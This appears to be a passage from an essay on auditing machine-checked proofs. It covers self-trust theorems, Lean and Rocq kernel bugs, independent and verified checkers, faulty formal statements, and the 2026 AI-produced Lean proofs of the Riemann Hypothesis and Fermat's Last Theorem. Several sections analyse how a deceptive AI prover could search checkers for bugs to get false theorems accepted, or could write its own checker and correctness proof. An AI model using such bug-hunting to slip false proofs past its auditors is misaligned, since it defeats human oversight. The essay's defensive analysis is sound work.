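That agreement falls short of trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* points out that a reasoner could expect its later self to find the right answer and then believe the opposite, and the later estimate would still average 50 cents. The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly, it states that if we condition on the later price being above 90 cents, today's probability that the digit is even is at least about 90%. The same holds for any other threshold.

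The theorem needs a slightly blurred threshold, which gives no weight to later prices at or below 90 cents, full weight to those above, say, 91 cents, and partial weight to those in between. With a sharp threshold, a sentence equivalent to "my later price will be at most 90 cents" would break the rule, because it is false exactly when its later price is above 90 cents.

The later self uses the same theory and algorithm, so this is approval of a system of equal logical strength. Its only advantage is more time to compute. But the guarantee holds only in the limit: the error shrinks towards zero as the days pass, and the theorem gives no date by which it will be small. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a decision on one particular successor on one particular day. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if the prices on its first billion days were replaced with nonsense.

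It also concerns later days of the same program, but a successor usually has new code. Follow-up posts under the forum topic *tiling agents* include "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard" (2018).

Coding agents that edit their own code already choose successors without proofs or guarantees of this sort. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues write that recent systems favour versions that score higher on software engineering tests, on the assumption that these will also lead to better versions later. They found that the scores don't match the agents' potential for further self-improvement.

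## Whether the checker program itself can be trusted

A system that can replace every part of itself except its proof checker depends heavily on that checker being correct, as does anyone who accepts a formal proof without reading it. Even if the checker's theory is consistent, the program the auditor runs to apply the theory's rules can have bugs. One bug may be enough to make the program accept a proof of 0 = 1, from which any statement can be proved.

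### What an acceptance depends on

A checker's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for its acceptance of a proof to be reliable. In Lean, this starts with the kernel. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about the kernel, it finds the type of each expression, simplifies expressions, tests whether two expressions are equal by calculation, and checks the definitions of new types. Optional extensions let it calculate directly with numbers and text. Without them, it would represent 8,051 as "the next number after" applied 8,051 times to 0, and it would multiply 83 by 97 by counting up to the answer. For large numbers, the official kernel's extensions use an ordinary arithmetic library, so the trusted base includes that library too.

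Lean's developers wrote the official kernel in C++, so a compiler must translate it into machine code without changing what it does. Ken Thompson showed in a 1984 lecture that a compiler can put a back door into the programs it translates, including new versions of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. The machine code also depends on the operating system and the processor. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor learned that it calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

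An auditor who uses a separate checker also relies on the code that reads the proof file. Breitner (2026) opened a discussion of such checkers in *Lean Kernel Arena*, where one participant pointed out that a bug in this code could change the meaning of a theorem. Nobody is likely to catch such a change by looking at the file. Hanson reported in the same discussion that the file for n + Sm = S(n + m), which is an axiom in PA and a one-line theorem in Lean, has 572 lines with all the definitions it needs.

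The kernel is probably the weakest of these parts. People use the same compilers and processors for many other purposes and tend to notice when they fail, and a random hardware fault is more likely to crash a checker than to turn a rejection into an acceptance. A kernel does one specialised job, and a missing check in it has no visible effect until someone submits a proof that should have failed that check.

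### Kernel bugs in 2026

People have been finding kernel bugs for years. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found an average of one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. In 2026, a single researcher using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The proof had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, also accepted it. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in the programming language Rust and announced in *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)* (2024) that it was ready for Lean 4.

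On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The Lean developers posted a repair an hour later, according to their own account, which is quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Breitner reviewed the repair and suggested improvements. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note from Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, dates the corrected version to the same day.

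The cause was two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel left out a check on part of a certain kind of type definition. Nanoda made that check but left out a different one. Jeremy Chen had reported Nanoda's bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The rules of Lean's theory forbid what the two programs let through, so neither mistake was in the theory itself.

Honest users were unlikely to run into the Lean bug. The software that normally prepares definitions for the kernel has its own checks that would have caught the bad one, so a proof could reach the fault only by bypassing that software. Years of correct verdicts on ordinary proofs were therefore no evidence that the fault was absent. The auditor that compares only last digits has the same weakness.

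Kumar believes the disproof appeared just after the nanoda report by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that the disproof may have appeared when it did because models strong enough to find the Lean bug have only recently become available.

The developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since it took different bugs in two programs to get the false proof through. They also concluded that people who rely on this method need current versions of both programs. The Lean FRO warns that the kernel bug also defeated Comparator, a tool that compares an untrusted proof with the theorem it is supposed to prove. The FRO has promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

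This proof attracted attention because it claimed to settle a famous problem in the unexpected direction. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the case, opens by mockingly announcing the refutation as sensational news. It also says that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. But a prover who wanted to deceive could have used the same bug to prove any statement, and would have chosen one that everyone already expected to be true.

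One remedy is to keep the code that defines complicated types out of the kernel. Lean's kernel contains this code, and the July bug was in it. In HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, code outside the kernel builds such types from simpler ones, and the kernel checks each step. A mistake in that outside code can make a definition fail but can't produce a false theorem.

### Writing the same checker several times

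An auditor can run several checkers on a proof stored in a file and accept the proof only if they all accept it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason, that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to appear in one written in another language. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026.

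Adding a second checker greatly reduces the risk from accidental errors. If each checker lets through one faulty proof in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will let through about one in 100 million.

Failures in different programs are often correlated. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People find the same parts of a problem hard and make mistakes there.

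Two checkers can also share mistakes when one is partly copied from the other. Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean, also had the July bug because its treatment of type definitions was translated from the official kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the checker probably shares other bugs with the official kernel as a result. By contrast, kiota was written from scratch, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* explains that the program derives certain facts itself instead of trusting the proof file's statements of them.

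### A public test suite for Lean's checkers

The Lean Kernel Arena, which Breitner announced in January 2026, runs every submitted checker on the same proofs and publishes the results. It grew from five checkers in February to 36 by late November, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. Some are variants of one another, so fewer than 36 are independent.

The suite has 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. A checker may also decline a test, for example because it doesn't support some feature of Lean, and the arena counts crashes and timeouts as declining. The arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, and only then by how few valid ones they reject and by speed. This is the right order for an auditor, because accepting an invalid proof can invalidate the whole audit, while rejecting a valid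 one wastes time.

The official kernel now gets all 247 tests right. Nine of the 36 checkers, several of them unfinished, accept at least one invalid proof, and one of the nine accepts a proof that appears to test for the July bug. A more instructive failure is a kernel that AI agents wrote entirely by themselves, in a new language designed for such agents. Its Lean Kernel Arena page, *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, describes it as sound by construction, but it accepts two of the invalid proofs.

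According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the arena can't distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures and reports them all as rejections, so its perfect record on invalid proofs could include some crashes. More importantly, the arena's invalid proofs are only ones that somebody has already thought of. Breitner wrote a deliberately simple kernel for the arena and commented that it should be sound but probably isn't. He offered a drink to anyone who found a hole in it, because each hole would reveal a missing test.

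Work on the tests uncovered problems in both external checkers that existed at the time. It was hard to say whether one of these problems counted as a bug. Nanoda accepted declarations labelled as theorems whose content was not a statement. Breitner agreed that nobody could use this to prove a contradiction, but the official kernel rejected such declarations, and he had little else to use as a specification. Bailey added the check the same evening.

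If the official kernel is the specification, though, then by definition it never has a bug. Breitner raised this problem himself, and the suite now has 30 further tests with no correct answer. Three of them concern equality. Under Lean's rules, if a equals b by calculation and b equals c, then a equals c. In one example, the official kernel accepts the first two equations but rejects the third. This makes the kernel incomplete, because it rejects something that follows from the rules, but not unsound. A checker that accepted the third equation would be correct even though it disagreed with the official kernel.

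### A prover that searches for bugs

The calculation that gave one chance in 100 million assumed that errors happen by accident. It no longer applies if a prover that wants to deceive looks for bugs on purpose. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours of searching to find a usable bug in each of two checkers. The prover can search one program at a time and keep what it finds, so finding both bugs takes 2,000 hours rather than a million.

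The prover also needs a single proof that gets past both checkers, which may be difficult or impossible for a given pair of bugs. In July this was possible because the kernel bug, as the Lean FRO explains, can combine with unrelated bugs in another checker. The two programs had different authors, languages and faults, so they were independent in every way that matters for accidental errors.

Adding checkers helps a lot if some of them might have no usable bug, since one such checker is enough to stop every false proof. If each of ten checkers independently had a 50% chance of containing a bug that the prover could find, the chance that all ten had one would be 1 in 1,024. But a strong prover may find a bug in almost every program it examines. Ten checkers would then make its search about ten times as long, which may not be much of an obstacle for a company with a data centre.

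In return, the auditor can use the same models to look for bugs first, as the researcher working on Rocq did, and every repair is permanent. It can also keep the proof and check it again later. A false proof that gets past every checker available when the prover submits it may still fail against one written afterwards. A version of nanoda only a week newer would have rejected the Collatz file. Rechecking is a good defence in mathematics, where correcting a mistake can usually wait, but a poor one for a program that a company installs as soon as the checker accepts its safety proof.

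### Two things to prove about a checker

No number of tests can show that a checker has no bugs, but a proof can. "Proving the checker correct" covers two tasks. The first is to show that the program follows its rules, meaning that whenever it accepts a sentence, the sentence has a derivation in the theory. The second is to show that the rules are consistent. The July bugs made the program break its rules, whereas a contradiction in ZFC would mean that the rules themselves are inconsistent.

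John Harrison, who wrote the proof assistant HOL Light, wanted to verify both that its logic, higher-order logic (HOL), is correct and that its kernel, only about 400 lines of OCaml, implements that logic correctly. He thought that verifying HOL Light requires a logic that goes beyond HOL. If HOL could prove that HOL Light accepts everything HOL proves and never accepts 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out unless HOL is inconsistent.

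Paulson replies that Gödel's theorem bears only on the consistency of the rules. To show that a program follows its rules, one reasons about what the program does. For the checker that approved the five-line proof of 1 + 1 = 2, the argument would be that it accepts a line only if the line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. By induction on the number of lines, every accepted line has a derivation. This argument works for any axioms, even if one of them is 0 = 1, so it can't establish that they are consistent. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't prevent a theory from proving that its own checker follows the rules.

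Both are right, and they mean different things by verifying HOL Light. Paulson's distinction is more useful in practice, because nearly all the failures people find are cases where a checker doesn't follow the rules of its logic. People find a new kernel bug almost every year but have never found a contradiction in HOL or ZFC. A theory can prove that its own checker follows the rules, which is the property that keeps failing.

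A proof that the checker is correct does need a theory that the auditor trusts to some extent. The proof must establish that whenever the checker accepts, there is a derivation. If the proof also shows how to read that derivation off the program's run, then a calculation could refute the claim if it were false. So it is enough for the theory to be consistent, as with the Riemann Hypothesis.

### Harrison's two proofs

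In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used HOL Light to check proofs about HOL Light. To get around Gödel's theorem, he strengthened the logic used for the proof in one case and weakened the logic being examined in the other.

HOL has an axiom that an infinite collection exists. For the first proof, Harrison added another axiom, which supplies a collection large enough to contain an interpretation of every type in HOL. With that axiom, HOL Light proved that ordinary HOL is consistent. The second proof needed no new axiom, but it showed only that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent. Every type in that weaker logic can be finite, and the infinite collection that HOL already has is large enough to hold them all.

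Both proofs also covered a detailed model of the program, which Harrison called imperfect. The model left out the part of the kernel that lets users introduce definitions. It also described HOL Light's functions in logic instead of in the OCaml code that computers run. No proof about the logic would have revealed that, for years, OCaml allowed a program to change a piece of text after creating it, including the names inside a finished theorem.

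### Milawa and Candle

Later projects verified both the logic and the program that runs it on a machine. In 2014 Magnus Myreen and Jared Davis published a proof, checked in HOL4, that the Milawa prover accepts only true statements. Milawa lets users replace its entire checker with one that proves nothing the original could not. Its logic covers finite data such as numbers and lists, and it includes induction up to ε₀, the principle Gentzen used to prove PA consistent.

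The proof has three layers. First, everything that Milawa's logic proves is true under its intended meaning. Second, the checker, a Lisp program, follows the rules of that logic even after users have replaced parts of it. Third, the system that Myreen and Davis built to run Lisp programs for this purpose runs them correctly in the machine code of ordinary processors. HOL is stronger than Milawa's logic, so the proof needed no new axioms. The proof still assumes that the HOL4 description of the processor is accurate and that the hardware and operating system work correctly.

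In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of the same kind. They wrote it in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct. They proved that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. This result has to cover anything a user types, because HOL Light users write their own programs to construct proofs, and one of those programs could be written to forge a theorem.

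HOL4 checked this proof as well. The logic used for the proof is no stronger than the logic being examined, so Gödel's theorem applies and the proof needs an extra assumption, as Harrison said. The assumption is that some structure satisfies a short list of set theory axioms, including one for the existence of an infinite set. The list is considerably weaker than ZFC, so almost any mathematician would grant the assumption.

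### Checkers for richer theories

Rocq and Lean have more complicated theories than HOL, and their kernels are larger and harder to verify. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* describes a fairly efficient checker for most of Coq's theory and proves in Coq that the checker is correct. While working on it, the team found that the official checker rejected some valid proofs, a bug the developers fixed in Coq 8.14.

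That project also shows that the two tasks can't always be fully separated. The checker compares expressions by simplifying them, so proving that it always gives an answer requires proving that simplification always ends. That would imply that Coq's theory is consistent, which Coq can't prove, so the team had to assume that simplification always ends. A checker that stops after a fixed number of steps would be sound without this assumption, but it might fail to accept some valid proofs.

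Carneiro has been doing similar work for Lean. His lean4lean was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Because he wrote it in Lean, he can also prove theorems in Lean about what it does. So far he has proved parts of it correct, and the work exposed a soundness bug that the developers then fixed. The proofs evidently didn't cover how it handles type definitions, or they would have revealed the July bug.

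The consistency of the rules is a separate part of Carneiro's project. According to the abstract of a January 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean's theory is sound under its intended interpretation in set theory. The proof existed on paper, in Carneiro's thesis.

Two newer checkers, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), reportedly come with proofs that they are sound relative to set theory. Neither gives a wrong answer in the Lean Kernel Arena. Each rejects 94 of the 97 invalid proofs, accepts 144 of the 150 valid ones, and declines the other nine. Both decline the 863-megabyte file for Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. Con-ron checks Mathlib in under 10 minutes of processor time and con-leche in 17, while the official kernel takes almost 34.

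The arena's results don't state which set theory the soundness proofs assume or which program checked them, and an auditor would need to know both. Lean's theory is as strong as ZFC with inaccessible cardinals, as Bresolin and Mamino recall. If ZFC could prove that a checker accepts every valid Lean proof but never a contradiction, it would also prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. So a soundness proof for a checker of the whole theory must assume inaccessible cardinals or something equally strong. A soundness proof with weaker assumptions can cover only a checker that declines some valid proofs, such as those that use many universes.

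### Where the regress stops

A program checked each of these correctness proofs, and that program could have bugs too. HOL4 checked the proofs for Candle and Milawa, but it has no correctness proof of its own. Verifying HOL4 would require another checker, which would itself need to be verified.

One way to end the sequence is to have a checker check itself. The arena's valid tests include a 669-megabyte file called con-leche, presumably exported from the project of that name, and the con-leche checker accepts it in about a minute and a half. Acceptance alone proves nothing, since a program that accepts every file would accept a proof of its own correctness. But writing such a proof is a good way to find bugs, because the people writing it have to justify every step the program takes and will usually get stuck where a check is missing. Work on Coq and lean4lean exposed faults in official kernels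 this way. The method depends on those people being honest, because someone who wanted to hide a bug could use that bug to get the correctness proof accepted.

In practice, people trust a checker without further verification if it is short enough to read, runs on ordinary hardware, and uses axioms they already accept. Any programmer can read the short Python checkers for SAT proofs and for PA in an afternoon. HOL Light's 400 lines take longer, but many people have read them. A sceptic can still write another checker or run the same one on a different make of processor.

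Stopping there is reasonable because another proof would remove little doubt. For Candle to accept a falsehood despite its correctness proof, the description of the processor would have to be wrong in a way that matters, the hardware would have to fail, or HOL4 would have to have a bug that accidentally let a false step into this particular proof. Further verification also can't make the axioms true. Well before this point, an auditor should worry more about whether the formal theorem means what people think it means.

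To get a false theorem past Candle, a deceptive prover needs a bug in Candle, and finding a bug in HOL4 doesn't give it one. HOL4 only had to check Candle's correctness proof, which Candle's designers wrote in good faith before the prover was involved. A bug in HOL4 therefore matters only if the designers ran into it by accident, and a good record on ordinary proofs is evidence against such accidents. This advantage is lost if the AI system whose proofs the checker will check also writes the checker and its correctness proof, because that system might search HOL4 for bugs.

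## Whether the theorem proved is the one that was meant

Even a checker without bugs can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. A number is perfect if its divisors, not counting the number itself, add up to it. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Nobody knows whether an odd number can be perfect. Suppose a prover claims that none can, and sends a Lean proof of this theorem:

```
def Perfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

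theorem no_odd_perfect : ∀ n : ℕ, 1 < n → Odd n → ¬ Perfect n
```

The first line defines "perfect" by requiring the sum of n's divisors to equal n. The second states that no odd number greater than 1 is perfect. The mistake in the definition is easy to miss. In Mathlib, Lean's main library, `divisors` includes the number itself, so the definition should have used `properDivisors`, which leaves it out. The divisors of any n above 1 include 1 and n, which already add up to n + 1, so no number above 1, odd or even, is perfect by this definition. The theorem is therefore true, and any working checker will accept a proof of it, but it shows nothing about perfect numbers as usually defined.

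In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a writer called Sonny left the condition "n is at least 2" out of the definition of a prime and then proved that 1 is prime. Lean's own checker and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the proof. Independent checkers help catch bugs in a checker, but they can't catch this error because the proof is valid under the definition Sonny gave.

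Trying the definition on a known case helps. The faulty definition counts 6 among its own divisors, which then add up to 12, so by that definition 6 isn't perfect. To run this test, an auditor has to know one perfect number, but nothing about odd perfect numbers.

Faulty formal statements can be more common among announced solutions than among the problems attempted, because a mistake that makes a statement trivial also makes it easy to prove. If a mistake instead makes the statement false, the prover fails and nobody hears about it. Suppose an AI system attempts Lean versions of 100 open problems, five of which are trivial by mistake, and it solves those five and five of the others. Then 5% of the statements it attempted are faulty, but half of its announced solutions are. So an auditor has more reason to reread a formal statement after someone has proved it than before.

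### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note claiming a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. He published the claimed proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. In the note, Alpöge mentioned a machine-written prose version of more than 250,000 pages, though he later apologised for a joke about that figure.

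Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions on his blog for any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions in the proof's favour and declared "full confidence" in it.

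Programs can answer the last three questions. For the second, dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof file. For the third, volunteers wrote the intended statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same statement. This rules out the trick of redefining a familiar word somewhere in the 17 million lines.

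For the fourth, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists these results from the first day:

| Program | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Each compiled module | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | The exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | The exported proof | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
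| lean4lean | Each compiled module | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after Sutherland raised a step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | The exported proof | Declined, because they don't support one type in the proof |

Con-leche gives more assurance than an ordinary second checker because it has a soundness proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the official Lean kernel checked this proof. The check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, so one large server is enough.

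Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on servers at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. He and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run the checks, so a model related to the prover helped to audit the proof. This would be worrying if they had published only a verdict, but they published the scripts or the commands and logs, and other people got the same results independently.

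The joint statement was slightly premature in counting Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported file. Maier reports that the kernel's check of that file was still running on the morning of 22 November, although the kernel had already accepted every module separately.

### Reading the statement

The first question took human judgement. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number and returns another. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is about all its other zeros. Mathlib's version states that for every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any whole number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

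Whole numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(n + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on, as intended. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one there. The condition that s is not 1 keeps this choice from affecting the hypothesis.

Reading that sentence isn't enough, because its meaning depends on how Mathlib defines the zeta function, complex numbers and everything beneath them. Even the file with only Alpöge's five headline statements, including the Riemann Hypothesis, contains 51,692 declarations, and nobody read all of those in a day. People trust the definitions because they have been used for years. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) uses them to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult with a wrong zeta function. The peer-reviewed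 paper also contains a formal statement of the hypothesis, written 16 months before the proof appeared. The prover therefore didn't choose the statement, and the people who wrote it had no reason to adjust it to suit a proof.

Another statement that avoids the zeta function is Robin's inequality, which is that the sum of n's divisors is less than 1.781… × n × ln(ln(n)) for every whole number n above 5,040. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that this inequality, like Lagarias's, is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Maier reports that the new proof, combined with an earlier formalisation, yields Robin's inequality, and that Comparator has confirmed this result too. Someone who can't judge Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read this statement instead and rely on Robin's published theorem for the equivalence. An auditor can often choose the equivalent statement whose definitions it understands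 best.

### The shorter proof and what is still open

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that six kernels, including Lean's own, accepted the short edition in a five-hour run, which settled the one check that had been unfinished.

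Nobody yet understands the proof from end to end. Rubinstein has published a 265-page working guide, written with three AI models and meant to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. As of 22 November, the guide derived the hypothesis from 13 other statements and proved none of them outright. The Lean proof covers these gaps, so they cast no doubt on the theorem, but the guide doesn't yet explain why the theorem is true.

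Formal recognition may take years. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute considers its $1 million prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication and gained general acceptance, and at least two years have then passed. In early December *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the institute hadn't decided what to do. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI had produced the proof.

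These are reasonable complaints about what mathematics is for, but they don't count against the audit. The auditors wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true, and they found out without understanding why.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is far easier to audit: no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A teenager can tell whether a formal version means the same thing. Leaving out "positive" would make the statement false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so a working checker would reject any attempted proof.

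The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days in 2026. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. An earlier attempt had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The successful attempt used a shared map of which statements still needed proofs.

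Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code himself. A comparator confirmed that its final theorem matches the one in Mathlib. To look for cheating, he also had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and he read the list. Those lines, about 100 of them, only set up a convenience for writing proofs. The result hardly changed his view of the theorem, since he already thought Andrew Wiles's proof was 99.9% likely to be correct, but it impressed him as a demonstration that AI can formalise thousands of pages of literature.

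The agents had to translate a great deal of published mathematics, and some of their 29,500 intermediate theorems may not mean what the published versions do. These mismatches don't affect whether Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, because the checker rejects any proof of a false lemma, and a true lemma can support the rest of the proof even if it differs from the published one. Only the final statement and the definitions it uses need to be faithful. But anyone who wants to reuse a lemma has to compare it with the original.

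### Manuscripts without a formal proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, because a sign error had ruined a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more.

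The unformalised results have to be audited by mathematicians who read the prose, and there aren't enough of them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) recounts that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

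A Lean proof also doesn't show that the paper published with it is correct. In September OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but nobody has checked the paper's argument, which is the one mathematicians have been trying to follow. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* notes that people also disagree about whether the theorem answers the original prize question, which can't be settled by checking the proof in Lean.

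### How often translations are faithful

The Riemann Hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem are famous, and experts had already stated both in Lean. Most claims an auditor might want to check have no expert-written Lean statement. If an AI system writes the statement, how often does it match the intended claim?

In 2025 Auguste Poiroux and colleagues measured how often models correctly translate undergraduate mathematics into Lean. They took exercises that already had a Lean statement written by a person, asked models to translate the English versions, and had a program try to prove each translation equivalent to the human one. The best methods succeeded on 45.1%, though the true share is probably somewhat higher, since the program can miss an equivalence that holds. They did worse on 619 statements from research projects unless they also saw the surrounding definitions. Models have improved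 a lot since then. But the checker corrects a model's proofs and not its translations, so a model that can write a proof of a million lines can still misread a sentence.

The human versions are also an imperfect standard. In 2025, Guoxin Chen and colleagues had experts review 859 formal statements and found errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of those written by human experts.

Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh studied how such errors affect a whole system. They used miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems in English and Lean. In published results, accuracy was 97% for translating these problems and 69% for proving them, so a system that does both should solve about two-thirds. When they gave credit only for proofs of the original English problem, the best combination of translator and prover solved about 36%. The English and Lean versions differed in more than half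 of the problems, and some of the Lean versions were easier. After they corrected the set, the best system reached 70%.

The mistake can also happen before anyone writes a formal statement. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 from a list of Paul Erdős's open problems to an AI prover called Aristotle, which produced a Lean proof within hours. Terence Tao explained afterwards that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers and had left out an important condition in two of them. Without that condition, the solution follows from a known result. The formal statement matched the wording that left out the condition, which wasn't the problem Erdős meant to pose.

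An auditor can ask two people or models for separate formal translations of the sentence and have a checker prove that they are equivalent. This catches careless slips, but not a misreading that both share or an error in the sentence itself, so Erdős's problem would have passed.

### A verified program with two bugs

A mathematical statement usually concerns objects that people defined precisely long ago. For software, somebody has to write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do, often without a textbook to copy it from. Metz adds that designers can't anticipate everything that goes wrong once people use a program.

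The compression library lean-zip is a good example because its proofs appear to be sound. Ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used C library, in Lean and proved theorems about the result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of the main theorems, which states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged at both steps. Lean-zip does more than that. It also has proofs about the compression format, and de Moura (2026) told an audience in March, in *Lean*, that it passed zlib's tests.

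The blog's author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then asked it to find faults. Claude ran the program nearly 106 million times over about 19 hours on deliberately strange inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it.

One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP files, which nobody had verified. A ZIP file lists the size of its contents. A 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and lean-zip would try to allocate that much memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and then tries to write far more. This bug affected every version of Lean up to then.

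The first bug was outside the specification and the second was in the trusted base. Neither contradicts any theorem about lean-zip. But a user who heard that the library was "verified" would probably have assumed that a small file couldn't crash it.

A company's summary of a proof can likewise cover more than the proof does. In October 2025 two firms announced that they would verify the correctness of all the core "chips", or components, of SP1 Hypercube, which produces evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) described the achievement more narrowly in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, as strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

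AI agents now write specifications as well as proofs. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents did both for three existing programs, with almost no human involvement. They proved over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. But if an agent infers what a program should do from its code, it may write the code's bugs into the specification.

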